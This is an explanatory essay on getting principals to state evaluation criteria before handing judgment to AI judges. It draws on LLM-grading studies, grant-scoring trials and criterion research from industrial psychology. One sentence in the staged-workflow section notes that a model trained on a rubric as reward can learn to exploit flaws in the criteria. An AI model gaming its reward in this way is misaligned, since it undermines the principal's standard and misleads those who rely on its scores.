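# Eliciting Explicit Evaluation Criteria Before Delegating Judgment to AI

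## Delegating judgment to an AI and why the criteria must be stated

Organisations increasingly use language models for work that calls for judgment, such as scoring applications, grading essays, and choosing the better of two drafts. A model doing this work needs a standard for what counts as good. Eliciting explicit evaluation criteria means having the people who hold that standard put it into words before the model starts work. This is difficult because experienced graders can often tell strong work from weak long before they can explain the difference.

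The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI judges, and whose standard should determine the result. If a law firm has a model rank memos, the principal is the firm, not the lawyers who wrote the memos or the company that built the model.

A hypothetical programme officer at a foundation wants an AI to score the first round of grant applications. The foundation is the principal, and she speaks for it. She cares about how badly a community needs the project, whether the plan is feasible, what the team has done before, and whether the community supports the project. She also knows that polished prose tends to sway her, and she doesn't want it to.

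Her wish for help is realistic. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports an analysis showing that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Many funders are still only piloting AI themselves, according to DORA's *Navigating AI in Funding* (2026), an account of meetings with more than 40 representatives from around the world.

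### Judgment and checkable answers

Grading takes very little judgment when an exam question has an official answer, because the grader mostly compares the response with that answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much grading depends on it. Six inexpensive model configurations graded responses to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and Lin then removed the marking guidance for twelve of the questions in two steps. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from who graded them, was 0.880 with full guidance. It was essentially unchanged, at 0.888, when Lin removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

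Grant applications have no official correct score. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils and found that reviewers' scores for the same application correlated at only about 0.24. Funding panel members agreed more closely, at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores first. Project outcomes would not settle which applications were good either, because a vaccine project that fails because of unforeseeable side effects may still have been a good proposal.

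The best of the six models that Thelwall and colleagues tried read only two sections of each application, and its scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the human figure. When experts agree with one another this little, agreement with experts cannot define the correct score, so somebody has to decide what the score should mean. A foundation that funds rural clinics and one that funds basic physics could read the same application with equal care and rank it differently without either being wrong.

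### Standards, criteria, rubrics and judges

A tacit standard is one that somebody applies without having put it into words, and perhaps without being able to do so in full. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The team wanted the knowledge of the university's teaching consultants, one of whom spoke of handing over "all my tips and tricks" while working through simulated consultations. The consultants had more trouble editing a list of criteria. They often lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria, and one asked for more time to connect the list to personal working experience.

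A criterion is a stated standard for judging work, such as "the budget covers the staff that the plan requires". A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four properties of a rubric: its criteria are in plain language, they have an explicit structure, they divide into independent units, and different evaluators can check each unit and get the same result.

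Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide a judgment. The programme officer could ask for a holistic judgment, which is one overall impression of an application. An analytic rubric would ask for separate scores for community support, need, feasibility and record. An atomic rubric would break community support into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the application includes a letter from a local organisation. The question about the letter is the easiest to check, but also the easiest for an applicant without much support to satisfy.

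An AI judge is a language model that applies criteria to an output and returns a verdict or score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three methods: the judge picks the better of two outputs, rates a single output on a numeric scale, or gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion.

### Why write the standard down

If the officer asks the model for a score without giving it criteria, it applies whatever standard it absorbed in training, which she did not choose. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes such criteria as latent in the model's parameters and links this opacity to inconsistent judgments. The technical lead of the chatbot team had the same problem. Scores could change after an addition to the prompt, and without a justification the judge was "kind of a black box". *AsymmetryZero* (2026) argues that, as AI judging has developed,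 it has become clear that success depends on the clarity and quality of the specification the grader must follow.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its health research programme, built an AI prescreening system without a written specification. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation trained three language models on the full texts of past proposals and their peer-review scores. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models place it in the bottom class. Two human reviewers then look at the proposal and put it back if either has a reasonable doubt. In a trial alongside the 2022 call, the models flagged 116 of 546 proposals and the reviewers restored 30.

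At a workshop afterwards, the reviewers asked what criteria the models used. They were told that the models had "no specific evaluation criteria" and relied on statistical similarity to earlier proposals. So the models could put a proposal in the bottom class because it was unusual. This probably happened to at least one proposal, whose description differed greatly from what normally succeeds in the programme. The models flagged it and both reviewers agreed to discard it, but the ordinary process, running in parallel, funded it.

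The foundation did try to explain individual results. Its technical team recomputed each prediction with one section of the proposal left out, and could then report, for example, that the section on ethical and social aspects had lowered the score. This showed which section was weak but not what was wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues hold that applicants must be able to contest a removal, but it is hard to see how they could contest one based on resemblance to past proposals. The reviewers also worried that the models would pick up the biases of the small group whose past scores they learned from. An earlier check by the foundation had found no systematic bias in those scores. The programme officer had more reason to worry, since a model trained on her past scores would also learn her bias toward polished prose.

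Written criteria let people object to a specific part of a judgment. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov et al., 2026) turned a foundation's grant rubric into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 concrete checks. For each check, the model records a score, the evidence in the application and a rationale. The system then combines subcriterion scores into a weighted average for each criterion. A reviewer can see whether a low score comes from a missing document or from a budget that contradicts the plan, and can correct that entry without redoing the whole review. An applicant given the same record could point to the page containing a document that was marked missing.

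It is less clear whether the scores themselves are better. On 35 applications, SAGE reached a weighted kappa of 0.29 with the original reviews (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In a second round, kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for a simpler system that sent the model one prompt per criterion. But the reviewers in that round could see SAGE's drafts when they scored, and they had not seen the simpler system's output. Some of the gain may have come from the drafts influencing the reviewers' scores. The study is good evidence that a funder can inspect and correct such scores, but rather weak evidence that they are more accurate.

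### The case for leaving it unwritten

Instead of writing criteria, the officer could show the AI past applications with their scores, as "la Caixa" did, or choose between pairs of applications and have a model learn from her choices. The serious argument for this is that people seem to compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing on a scale, and that a list of criteria narrows attention to what its author thought of in advance.

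The best evidence comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, a lawyer either scored the answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose between them in pairs. The researchers had prompted a model to write each answer at three levels of quality, so they could compare both methods with an intended order that neither had defined. Rankings from the paired choices had a correlation of 0.908 with that order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a paired choice and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

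Those correlations overstate the gap for single judgments, because with only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Comparison still did clearly better when each pair of answers was counted separately. The lawyers' choices favoured the better answer 66.9 per cent of the time and the rubric scores 54.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

The win is harder to interpret because the better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. This is not necessarily a bias in legal work, since thorough answers tend to be long. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, objects that the prompts had raised or lowered every aspect of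 quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and a rubric captures that kind of difference. No one had validated the rubrics against graded answers, either.

The finding about length should worry the programme officer most, because polish may sway her choices as length swayed the lawyers'. The model would pick up this influence from a few hundred of her paired choices, and nobody reading the choices afterwards could detect it.

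Comparison can still work in grant-making. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how Stanford Impact Labs, a funder at Stanford University, first had AI agents analyse proposals one by one and found the results of little use for decisions. The lab then had the AI compare proposals in pairs, over a thousand times, and explain which was stronger and why. The ranking took two days and cost about $200, against roughly $3,000 for the usual process. On more than 200 past applications, the AI was as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at identifying the ones the lab had eventually funded. The lab acknowledges that no objective benchmark exists for the right shortlist, so it used its own past decisions, and such a test rewards a system for repeating them. The comparisons did produce written reasons, but nothing requires the judge to apply the same reasons from one comparison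 to the next.

Badly written criteria can also be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for AI judges fell from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 42.9 per cent with carelessly generated rubrics.

Comparison has the stronger direct evidence for accuracy, though most of that evidence here comes from a single legal study with artificial differences in quality. The case for stated criteria rests more on the need to explain a verdict when an applicant objects or a colleague asks about it. The officer's preferences would probably be enough if she only wanted help choosing between two drafts of a newsletter, but she has to answer for her grant decisions.

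The officer can use both approaches. *SoK* reports that on American law exams, an AI judge that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. *Auto-Rubric* infers explicit criteria from preference data. If the officer's choices yielded a criterion like "reads fluently", she could see it and remove it.

### From eliciting to training

The work follows a rough order. The officer first elicits the standard she and her colleagues use by asking, studying what good projects involve, or reviewing past decisions. She writes it up as criteria that an AI judge can apply, knowing that any list will omit part of what she wants (criterion deficiency) and include things unrelated to it (criterion contamination). Then she sets weights and rules for resolving conflicts between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests judges on pairs of answers, one complete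 and the other concise, using a rubric that does not rank completeness against conciseness. A judge that picks a winner has therefore made the trade-off for the principal. Next, the officer tries the criteria on real applications and revises them, partly because judging with them may change her mind about what she wants (criteria drift). Some principals also use the rubric as a reward for training a model, which can then learn to exploit any flaw in the criteria.

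Several fields have worked on parts of this problem, mostly independently. Industrial psychologists have spent decades studying what separates good work from bad in a given job and how measures of it go wrong. Decision analysts study how to work out what a person wants when the options are good in different ways. Machine-learning researchers came to the problem because they needed a way to score tasks that have no checkable answer.

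## How stated criteria miss what the principal wants

Industrial psychologists encountered this problem with hiring tests. To check whether a test identified good pilots, they had to compare its scores with some measure of good flying, and for a long time they used whatever measure was available. The Navy psychologist John Jenkins remarked in 1946 that the literature from 1920 to 1940 contained hundreds of articles on building tests and almost nothing on the performance that tests should predict. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, quotes a 1957 verdict on the field, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully", and considers it still apt three decades later.

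### The ultimate criterion and the actual one

The central idea is Robert Thorndike's ultimate criterion (1949), the whole end that choosing or training people is supposed to serve. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) treats it as an abstraction, useful mainly as a reminder that any real measure only approximates it. For the programme officer, the ultimate criterion is everything that makes an application worth funding by her foundation's standard. The actual criterion is what she uses in its place, such as a rubric and its scores.

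Relevance is the overlap between the actual criterion and the ultimate criterion. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* defines it as the share of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. In Brown's example, an employer might measure an administrative assistant's typing speed, punctuality and dealings with clients, but not filing, writing and creativity, though all six are part of doing the job well. The employer might also let the assistant's looks influence the rating. The missing skills make the criterion deficient, and the looks contaminate it.

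In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little systematic thought to building criteria. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists the four faults they classified as deficiency, contamination, unequal scale units and distortion through improper weighting.

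### The four faults in practice

The best-known case of deficiency comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces judged its selection tests by whether recruits finished advanced flight training. The tests predicted this very well. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes how the service sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9 per cent in the highest.

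Navy psychologists then tried to measure combat flying itself. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men on whose wing they would gladly fly and two whom they would not want flying on theirs. None of the tests strongly predicted these nominations. A parallel Army Air Forces programme, which used strike photographs and ratings among other measures, reached the same conclusion. As a criterion, finishing training apparently left out much of what made a good combat pilot. But the evidence is limited because only men who had passed training reached combat, and a test predicts less well among people it has already helped to select. The nominations may also have measured popularity.

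An AI judge's criterion is deficient whenever the judge isn't given information that matters. This could have happened in Thelwall and colleagues' study, where the model read only two sections of each grant application.

Other things a judge happens to know often contaminate the judgment. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical-reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the employee's decisions. SIOP also reports that supervisors' liking for their subordinates, their expectations and a shared ethnicity all influence ratings. The AI prescreening at "la Caixa" probably had a similar fault when it flagged an unusual proposal, since being unusual was not a defect by the foundation's own standard.

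Unequal scale units are easier to overlook. On a sound scale, one point represents the same gain at every level. Dailey (1990), in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*, collected several measures of how well 157 bank tellers handled cash, including the dollars missing from their tills and a supervisor's rating from one to ten. A missing dollar is the same amount for every teller, but moving from three to four on the supervisor's scale may not represent as much improvement as moving from eight to nine. An early-1950s review of criterion measures, later released by the Army Research Institute, lists this lack of definable units among the standing objections to ratings.

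The same thing could easily happen with an AI judge that scores feasibility out of ten. Suppose a plan that scores four cannot work and one that scores five can, while a plan that scores nine has a tidier timetable than one that scores eight. Once the officer averages the scores, an applicant can make up for an unworkable plan with a slightly better timetable elsewhere.

Weights can distort a criterion even when every element belongs in it. Experts set the weights for the Marine Corps's hands-on test of riflemen. Within the basic infantry tasks, they gave land navigation three times the weight of hand grenades, and a live-fire rifle task made up a quarter of the total. Land navigation scores correlated at 0.51 with the aptitude composite that the Marines used to assign recruits, while live-fire scores correlated at only 0.13. Shifting weight from live fire to navigation would therefore have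 made the aptitude test look better without any rifleman performing differently. The National Research Council argues that somebody has to judge whether the weighted total fits the mission before treating it as a benchmark, though it does not suggest that the Marines chose badly.

An AI judge may apply weights that nobody chose. For example, if a rubric lists completeness and conciseness without ranking them, the judge has to choose between them when they conflict.

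### What the faults cost in the grant example

A simplified version of the officer's problem shows how much the faults can matter. Let need (N), feasibility (F), record (R) and community support (S) be independent of one another, each with a variance of 1, and let the ultimate criterion be their sum:

U = N + F + R + S

Her rubric omits community support, and polished prose (P) creeps into the scores. Polish also has a variance of 1 and is independent of the rest. The actual criterion is then:

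A = N + F + R + P

The variances of independent quantities add, so U and A each have variance 4 and standard deviation 2. Their covariance comes only from the three aspects they share, so it is 3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. The same steps give the result of each repair.

| Actual criterion | Covariance with U | Variance | Correlation with U |
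|---|---|---|---|
| N + F + R + P (the faulty rubric) | 3 | 4 | 3 / (2 × √4) = 0.75 |
| N + F + R (polish removed) | 3 | 3 | 3 / (2 × √3) = 0.87 |
| N + F + R + S + P (support added) | 4 | 5 | 4 / (2 × √5) = 0.89 |
| N + F + R + S (both) | 4 | 4 | 4 / (2 × √4) = 1 |

Squaring the correlations gives relevance in Brown's sense. The faulty rubric accounts for 56 per cent of the variance in what the foundation wants. Removing polish alone raises this to 75 per cent, and adding support alone raises it to 80 per cent, so the two repairs help about equally here. Removing polish is easier to think of, because the officer already knows about her weakness for it, whereas nobody has put the missing aspect into words.

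In this example, wrong weights do less damage than a missing aspect unless they are badly wrong. A rubric that has the right four aspects but counts need twice still correlates at 5 / (2 × √7) = 0.94 with the ultimate criterion. Counting need three times lowers the correlation to 6 / (2 × √12) = 0.87, the same as leaving out community support.

In practice she cannot compute any of these figures, because she has no record of U, only her own past scores. Suppose those scores reflect her taste for polish as well as all four aspects, so that they equal N + F + R + S + P. The faulty rubric correlates with them at 4 / (2 × √5) = 0.89, which looks reassuring. Removing polish improves the rubric but lowers the correlation to 3 / (√3 × √5) = 0.77, so this check makes the better rubric look worse.

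The National Research Council describes the same problem in military testing. Scores on a written aptitude test will correlate with scores on a written test of job knowledge partly because people who are good at written tests do well on both. Anyone who validates an AI judge against human scores faces this problem if the humans and the model share a bias.

### Why deficiency is harder to find than unreliability

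Unreliability is inconsistency in measurement. The officer can check for it by having two people score the same applications, or by running the AI judge again, and comparing the results. She can't check for deficiency as directly, because she would have to compare her scores with the ultimate criterion, which nobody can observe.

Agreement among judges can even hide the problem. Suppose each judge's score equals the faulty criterion A plus an independent random error with a variance of 4. Two judges' scores then correlate at 4 / 8 = 0.5, and a single judge's scores correlate with the ultimate criterion at 3 / (2 × √8) = 0.53. As the officer averages the scores of more judges, the errors cancel out. Two large panels would agree almost perfectly, but their correlation with the ultimate criterion would level off at 0.75 because all the judges leave out community support.

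A funder that selects criteria because reviewers score them consistently may make this worse. Community support is probably harder to score consistently than whether a proposal includes a budget table, so a committee looking for consistent criteria would be tempted to drop community support. Dailey reports a related objection from the psychologist Nagle, who argued in 1953 that weighting each measure by its reliability makes the total more reliable without regard to whether it is relevant.

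For some purposes, unreliability is also the less harmful fault. Gottfredson points out that if researchers use a performance measure only to choose among hiring tests, and have enough data, they will choose the same tests with a noisy measure as with a precise one. They will choose the wrong tests if the measure has a bias that correlates with the tests. This only partly applies to the officer, because noise in her scores makes particular applicants lose their grants.

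Gottfredson argues that the criterion problem is mainly one of relevance, meaning how far the performance a measure captures serves the organisation's goals. Researchers could test relevance directly if they had good data on organisational success. Without such data, they have to rely on judgment, guided by some theory of what makes the organisation succeed. Asking experts helps less than one might expect, because researchers usually give them a list of tasks and ask which are important, and sometimes drop rare tasks before anyone has rated how critical they are. The list could therefore omit a soldier's ability to improvise when spare parts run out, even if the experts carefully rate every task on it.

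Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, offer a partial solution to the missing standard. When no available criterion is fully adequate, they propose treating the meaning of a score as a hypothesis and testing its implications. They cite a scale of attitudes to the church, which its developers checked by comparing the scores of churchgoers and non-churchgoers. The developers wanted to measure attitudes rather than attendance, but finding no difference between the groups would have been strong evidence against the scale. The officer could similarly collect applications from projects with strong and weak local backing and check whether her scores distinguish the two groups. This would expose the gap in her rubric only if she already suspected that it omitted local backing.

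Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become better than the standard that first justified it. People initially trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They came to trust it over touch because it gave more regular results, for example in measuring melting points. A rubric that begins as a description of the officer's impressions might likewise improve on them, particularly if it leaves out polish. However, the thermometer had physics to support it, and funders have far fewer stable regularities to check a score against.

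In educational and psychological testing, deficiency is called construct underrepresentation, which means that a test captures too little of the quality it is supposed to measure. Contamination is called construct-irrelevant variance, which means that something other than that quality affects the scores. The National Research Council uses these newer terms, which come from the psychologist Samuel Messick, to define deficiency and contamination. Messick's terms apply to any test, whereas the older ones developed around measures of success at work.

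Gottfredson distinguishes construct validity, whether a score captures the stated criterion, from relevance, whether that criterion is what the principal needs. An AI judge's scores can be valid in this sense without being relevant. If the rubric defines community support as having a letter from a local organisation, the judge might find every letter and the officer might still learn little about support. Comparing the judge with people who use the same rubric would reveal mistakes about the letters, but not that letters were the wrong thing to count.

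### What happened when the military measured jobs several ways

The Job Performance Measurement project is the largest attempt to compare criteria for the same work. In the 1980s, the four US military services built about 16 types of measure for a sample of enlisted jobs. They judged cheaper measures against hands-on tests, in which an examiner scores people as they carry out tasks from the job.

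Written tests of job knowledge did moderately well as substitutes for hands-on tests. Their correlations with hands-on scores ranged from 0.35 for Army vehicle mechanics to 0.61 for Marine machine gunners. Unreliability in both tests lowers these correlations, but the National Research Council estimates that correcting for it would raise the correlation for one group of Navy machinist's mates only from 0.43 to 0.55. Knowing how to do a job is evidently related to being able to do it, but not the same. Interviews in which Air Force personnel explained how they would do a task correlated with hands-on scores at 0.54 for jet engine mechanics and 0.81 for air traffic controllers, perhaps because so much of a controller's work is talking.

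Ratings, the most widely used criterion in personnel research, did much worse. In nine Army jobs, ratings of job-specific performance had correlations of 0.18 to 0.28 with hands-on scores, so the two shared at most about 8 per cent of their variance. For supervisors' ratings in the Navy and Air Force jobs, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37.

The raters were not necessarily wrong. A hands-on test measures what people can do that day, while a supervisor sees what they usually do, including whether they make an effort, keep discipline and lead others. The Army found signs that ratings captured such qualities and hands-on tests did not. The low correlations could therefore reflect contaminated ratings, deficient hands-on tests or both, and we can't tell from the correlations alone how much each contributed. The same uncertainty applies to a broader comparison cited by Brown, a 1995 meta-analysis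 by Bommer and colleagues in which objective measures, such as output, correlated at 0.389 with subjective ones, even after statistical correction.

Supervisors agree fairly well when they rate the same employee, and recent estimates of their agreement are higher than older ones. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, long the standard source, put the average correlation between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance at 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and reported 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also found 0.65 in 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee. All these figures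 are far above the 0.24 found for reviewers of British grant applications, although a supervisor can watch someone work for months and a reviewer sees one document.

Agreement was lower when ratings had consequences. Speer and colleagues report 0.60 for ratings that organisations actually used and 0.67 for ratings collected for research. Gottfredson cites a more extreme result, in which research and appraisal scores on the same measure were sometimes uncorrelated. An organisation that tests its criteria in a trial with nothing at stake may therefore overestimate how consistently people will apply them later.

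Other researchers have measured what accounts for the variance in ratings. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a study from 2000 that attributed only 21 to 25 per cent of it to the person being rated. *Reliability of Supervisor Ratings* analysed two samples totalling more than 700 employees and found that over 49 per cent of the variance was related to the rater. A general impression of the employee explained more than 27 per cent, and the separate dimensions of performance explained between 1 and 11 per cent.

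These shares are hard to reconcile with agreement of 0.65. Part of the conflict comes from how differences between raters are treated. If they are all error, ratings are poor measures. But two supervisors may see different sides of the same employee, and in the analysis of the two samples, counting even a moderate part of the rater-related variance as real information raised the reliability estimates considerably. Even high agreement would not show that supervisors had noticed everything the organisation values.

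Psychologists spent decades trying to improve ratings by redesigning the rating form. The behaviourally anchored rating scale, for example, gives an example of conduct for each point so that raters agree on what a "four" means. The National Research Council concludes that changing the format had no consistent effect on leniency, reliability or halo (the tendency to give someone similar marks on supposedly separate qualities). People who write rubrics for AI judges are trying something similar, though a model may respond to detailed instructions differently from a busy supervisor.

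### One score or several

Anyone with more than one criterion has to decide whether to combine them. Psychologists argued about this for decades. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews the wider work on criteria since 1917 and describes a shift from a narrow interest in prediction to the recognition that different parties judge performance by competing values.

Herbert Toops argued in 1944 for a composite criterion, a single score of general success for each person. In Dailey's account, the strongest argument for it is that every hiring decision combines the criteria somehow. A manager who looks at five separate scores still combines them privately, often without telling anyone how, whereas a formula shows how they are combined. Brogden and Taylor wanted to express the composite in money. As the Army Research Institute review describes their "dollar criterion", an analyst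 works out how each product or behaviour affects the organisation's efficiency, uses cost accounting to value a unit of each, and adds up the results. This would determine both the scale units and the weights, but many kinds of success have no convincing price.

Supporters of multiple criteria objected that a sum of unrelated things has no clear meaning. Raymond Cattell's example was that ten men with two bottles of beer are not the same as two men with ten bottles, though both add up to twelve. The officer could give an urgent project with a hopeless plan the same total as a trivial project with an excellent plan. Edwin Ghiselli argued that job performance has no general factor, even in simple tasks, so the measures should be kept separate.

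Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan suggested in 1971 that those who favoured a composite were trying to make practical decisions, while their opponents also wanted to understand behaviour. They advised using a weighted composite for the decision and analysing the separate criteria for understanding. Dailey followed this advice with the bank tellers, combining five measures under several weighting schemes, and found that the composites differed both statistically and in what they meant. He concluded that choosing and treating criteria is ultimately a matter of judgment.

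Later evidence has weakened Ghiselli's claim. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used 90 years of studies and found that a general factor remained after they controlled for halo and three other sources of error. However, Viswesvaran and Ones note in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* that psychologists have not agreed on what this factor means or where it comes from.

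An omission can do little harm when such a factor exists, because good qualities then tend to occur together. In the grant example, the four aspects were independent, and a rubric without community support or polish correlated at 0.87 with the ultimate criterion. If every pair of aspects correlated at 0.5 instead, the same rubric would reach 7.5 / √(6 × 10) = 0.97, because the three remaining aspects would partly predict the missing one. Before relying on this, the officer would need evidence that the aspects correlate in her applications. Her own scores are weak evidence, since halo would produce the same pattern. The pattern may also break down once applicants, or a model in training, start working towards the score.

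Schmidt and Kaplan's compromise seems right for funding decisions. The officer needs a total to rank the applications, but she should keep the separate scores beside it. Without them, a colleague would have no reason to ask why community support has no score.

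## Asking principals to list their criteria

The simplest way to get criteria from the programme officer is to ask her to write them down. She knows the work and wants the AI to judge well, so we might expect her list to be nearly complete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this expectation with people making important decisions of their own. They use "objectives" to mean whatever someone wants a decision to achieve, and treat "criteria" as a synonym.

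### What people leave out

In the first study, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school again and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives. They ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The researchers counted a ticked objective with no match as omitted.

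On average, the students ticked 13.6 objectives. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and omitted the other 7.6. Of the students, 71 per cent had omitted at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10 per cent had omitted the one they ranked first.

These students ranked their objectives just after seeing which ones they had missed, which could have affected the rankings, so in the second study 70 executive MBA students ranked theirs a week later. On average, they had omitted 7.7 of 14.3 relevant objectives, and 35 per cent had omitted their most important one.

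The third study gave people much more time. Twenty-eight students looking for a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult others. They still omitted, on average, 7.9 of 14.8 objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave the omitted objectives an average of 6.8 and the ones they had listed 7.4. They gave only 4.7 to a reasonable objective that few had ticked, so they were not rating everything highly. Bond and colleagues describe the omissions as nearly half, though the averages in all three studies come to slightly more than half.

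Keeney had seen something similar in 1995, when he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which a disc-drive manufacturer was assembling from about a dozen acquired firms. He spent about an hour with each, asked about topics including customers, shareholders and society, and sent each a written list to correct. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one named more than half.

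The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but none of them ticked the 39 objectives individually, so this is a looser test than the experiments. It may be more relevant to a foundation, though, because the officer's list will probably omit many criteria her colleagues would have named.

The experiments could overstate the problem, since participants could easily tick objectives just because they sounded sensible. They could also understate it, because the researchers accepted very loose matches. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to an objective about networking contacts. Bond and colleagues did not test whether incomplete lists led to worse decisions.

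### Which remedies worked

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people leave out objectives and how to help them list more. They had 94 students list what mattered in choosing a poster, then showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed some of its items. Of the 78 usable answers, 49 per cent described thinking about only a few aspects of the choice, and 36 per cent described not thinking hard enough. The researchers then tried to broaden people's thinking with sample objectives and category names, and to deepen it with a direct challenge.

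Sample objectives seem to have made people omit more of their own. In an experiment with 158 incoming MBA students, those who started with a blank page later recognised, on average, 7.9 objectives that they had omitted, compared with 10.8 for those who started with four examples. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four sample objectives concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

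In the same experiment, students who used category names, such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", wrote down 12.7 objectives instead of 9.2, but omitted just as many from the master list. Apparently they had divided their objectives more finely without covering more of the list. Categories seemed to help more in an experiment with 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, who saw them only after making a first list. Their first lists covered 9.6 of the objectives they later ticked, and the second attempt added 2.9. Some of that gain may have come simply from having a second attempt.

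The largest experiment tested different instructions for the second attempt. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, the researchers gave each student one of six instructions. Five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

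| Instruction after the first list | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| No warning; review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning; add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning; add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning; add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning; add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning; add any more, using four categories | 3.56 | 81.4% |

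The warning accounted for most of the difference. Without it, four students in five added nothing, presumably because they thought they had finished. Students given higher targets also added more objectives, though those asked to add nine added fewer than five on average. Adding categories to the warning helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance. Across all the instructions, students rated the objectives they added about as highly as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 on the nine-point scale).

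These figures are counts of what students wrote, and the category experiment showed that a longer list is not always more complete. A student with a target of nine might split one objective into two to reach it. Even so, a warning takes almost no effort, and duplicates are easier to fix than omissions.

### Why people cannot simply list their standard

The warning's success suggests that many people stop too early, but the evidence for narrow thinking is weaker than it looks. Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four categories and ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had listed unaided. In the first study, students had listed 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected from an even spread.

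But ranking the categories produces a gap like this by itself. If someone picks 6 of 14 objectives at random, from two categories of three and two of four, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the 6 on average and the emptiest about 0.6, which is almost what the researchers found. The remaining evidence is mainly the students' own explanations, and people are not always good at explaining their own thinking.

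People may also be unable to put some of their knowledge into words, however long they try. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". His example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is recognising a face. We rely on many small features while attending to the whole face, and if we focus on the features we tend to lose sight of the whole. The officer might likewise sense that an applicant understands a community without being able to say which details gave her that impression.

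Only 6 per cent of the students in the poster study said they could not put their objectives into words. This is weak evidence about expert judgment, because choosing a poster takes no expertise. The master-list method also cannot detect objectives people cannot put into words, because every item on a master list is something somebody has expressed.

Polanyi thought that people could recover some of this knowledge by studying a skill and identifying its parts, though they could never identify all of them. He also argued that definitions of things in the world ultimately depend on pointing to instances. If he is right, the officer will sometimes need to attach an example to a criterion instead of adding another sentence to it. Job analysts also work from instances when they interview experts about specific cases.

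People can also be wrong about what influences them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

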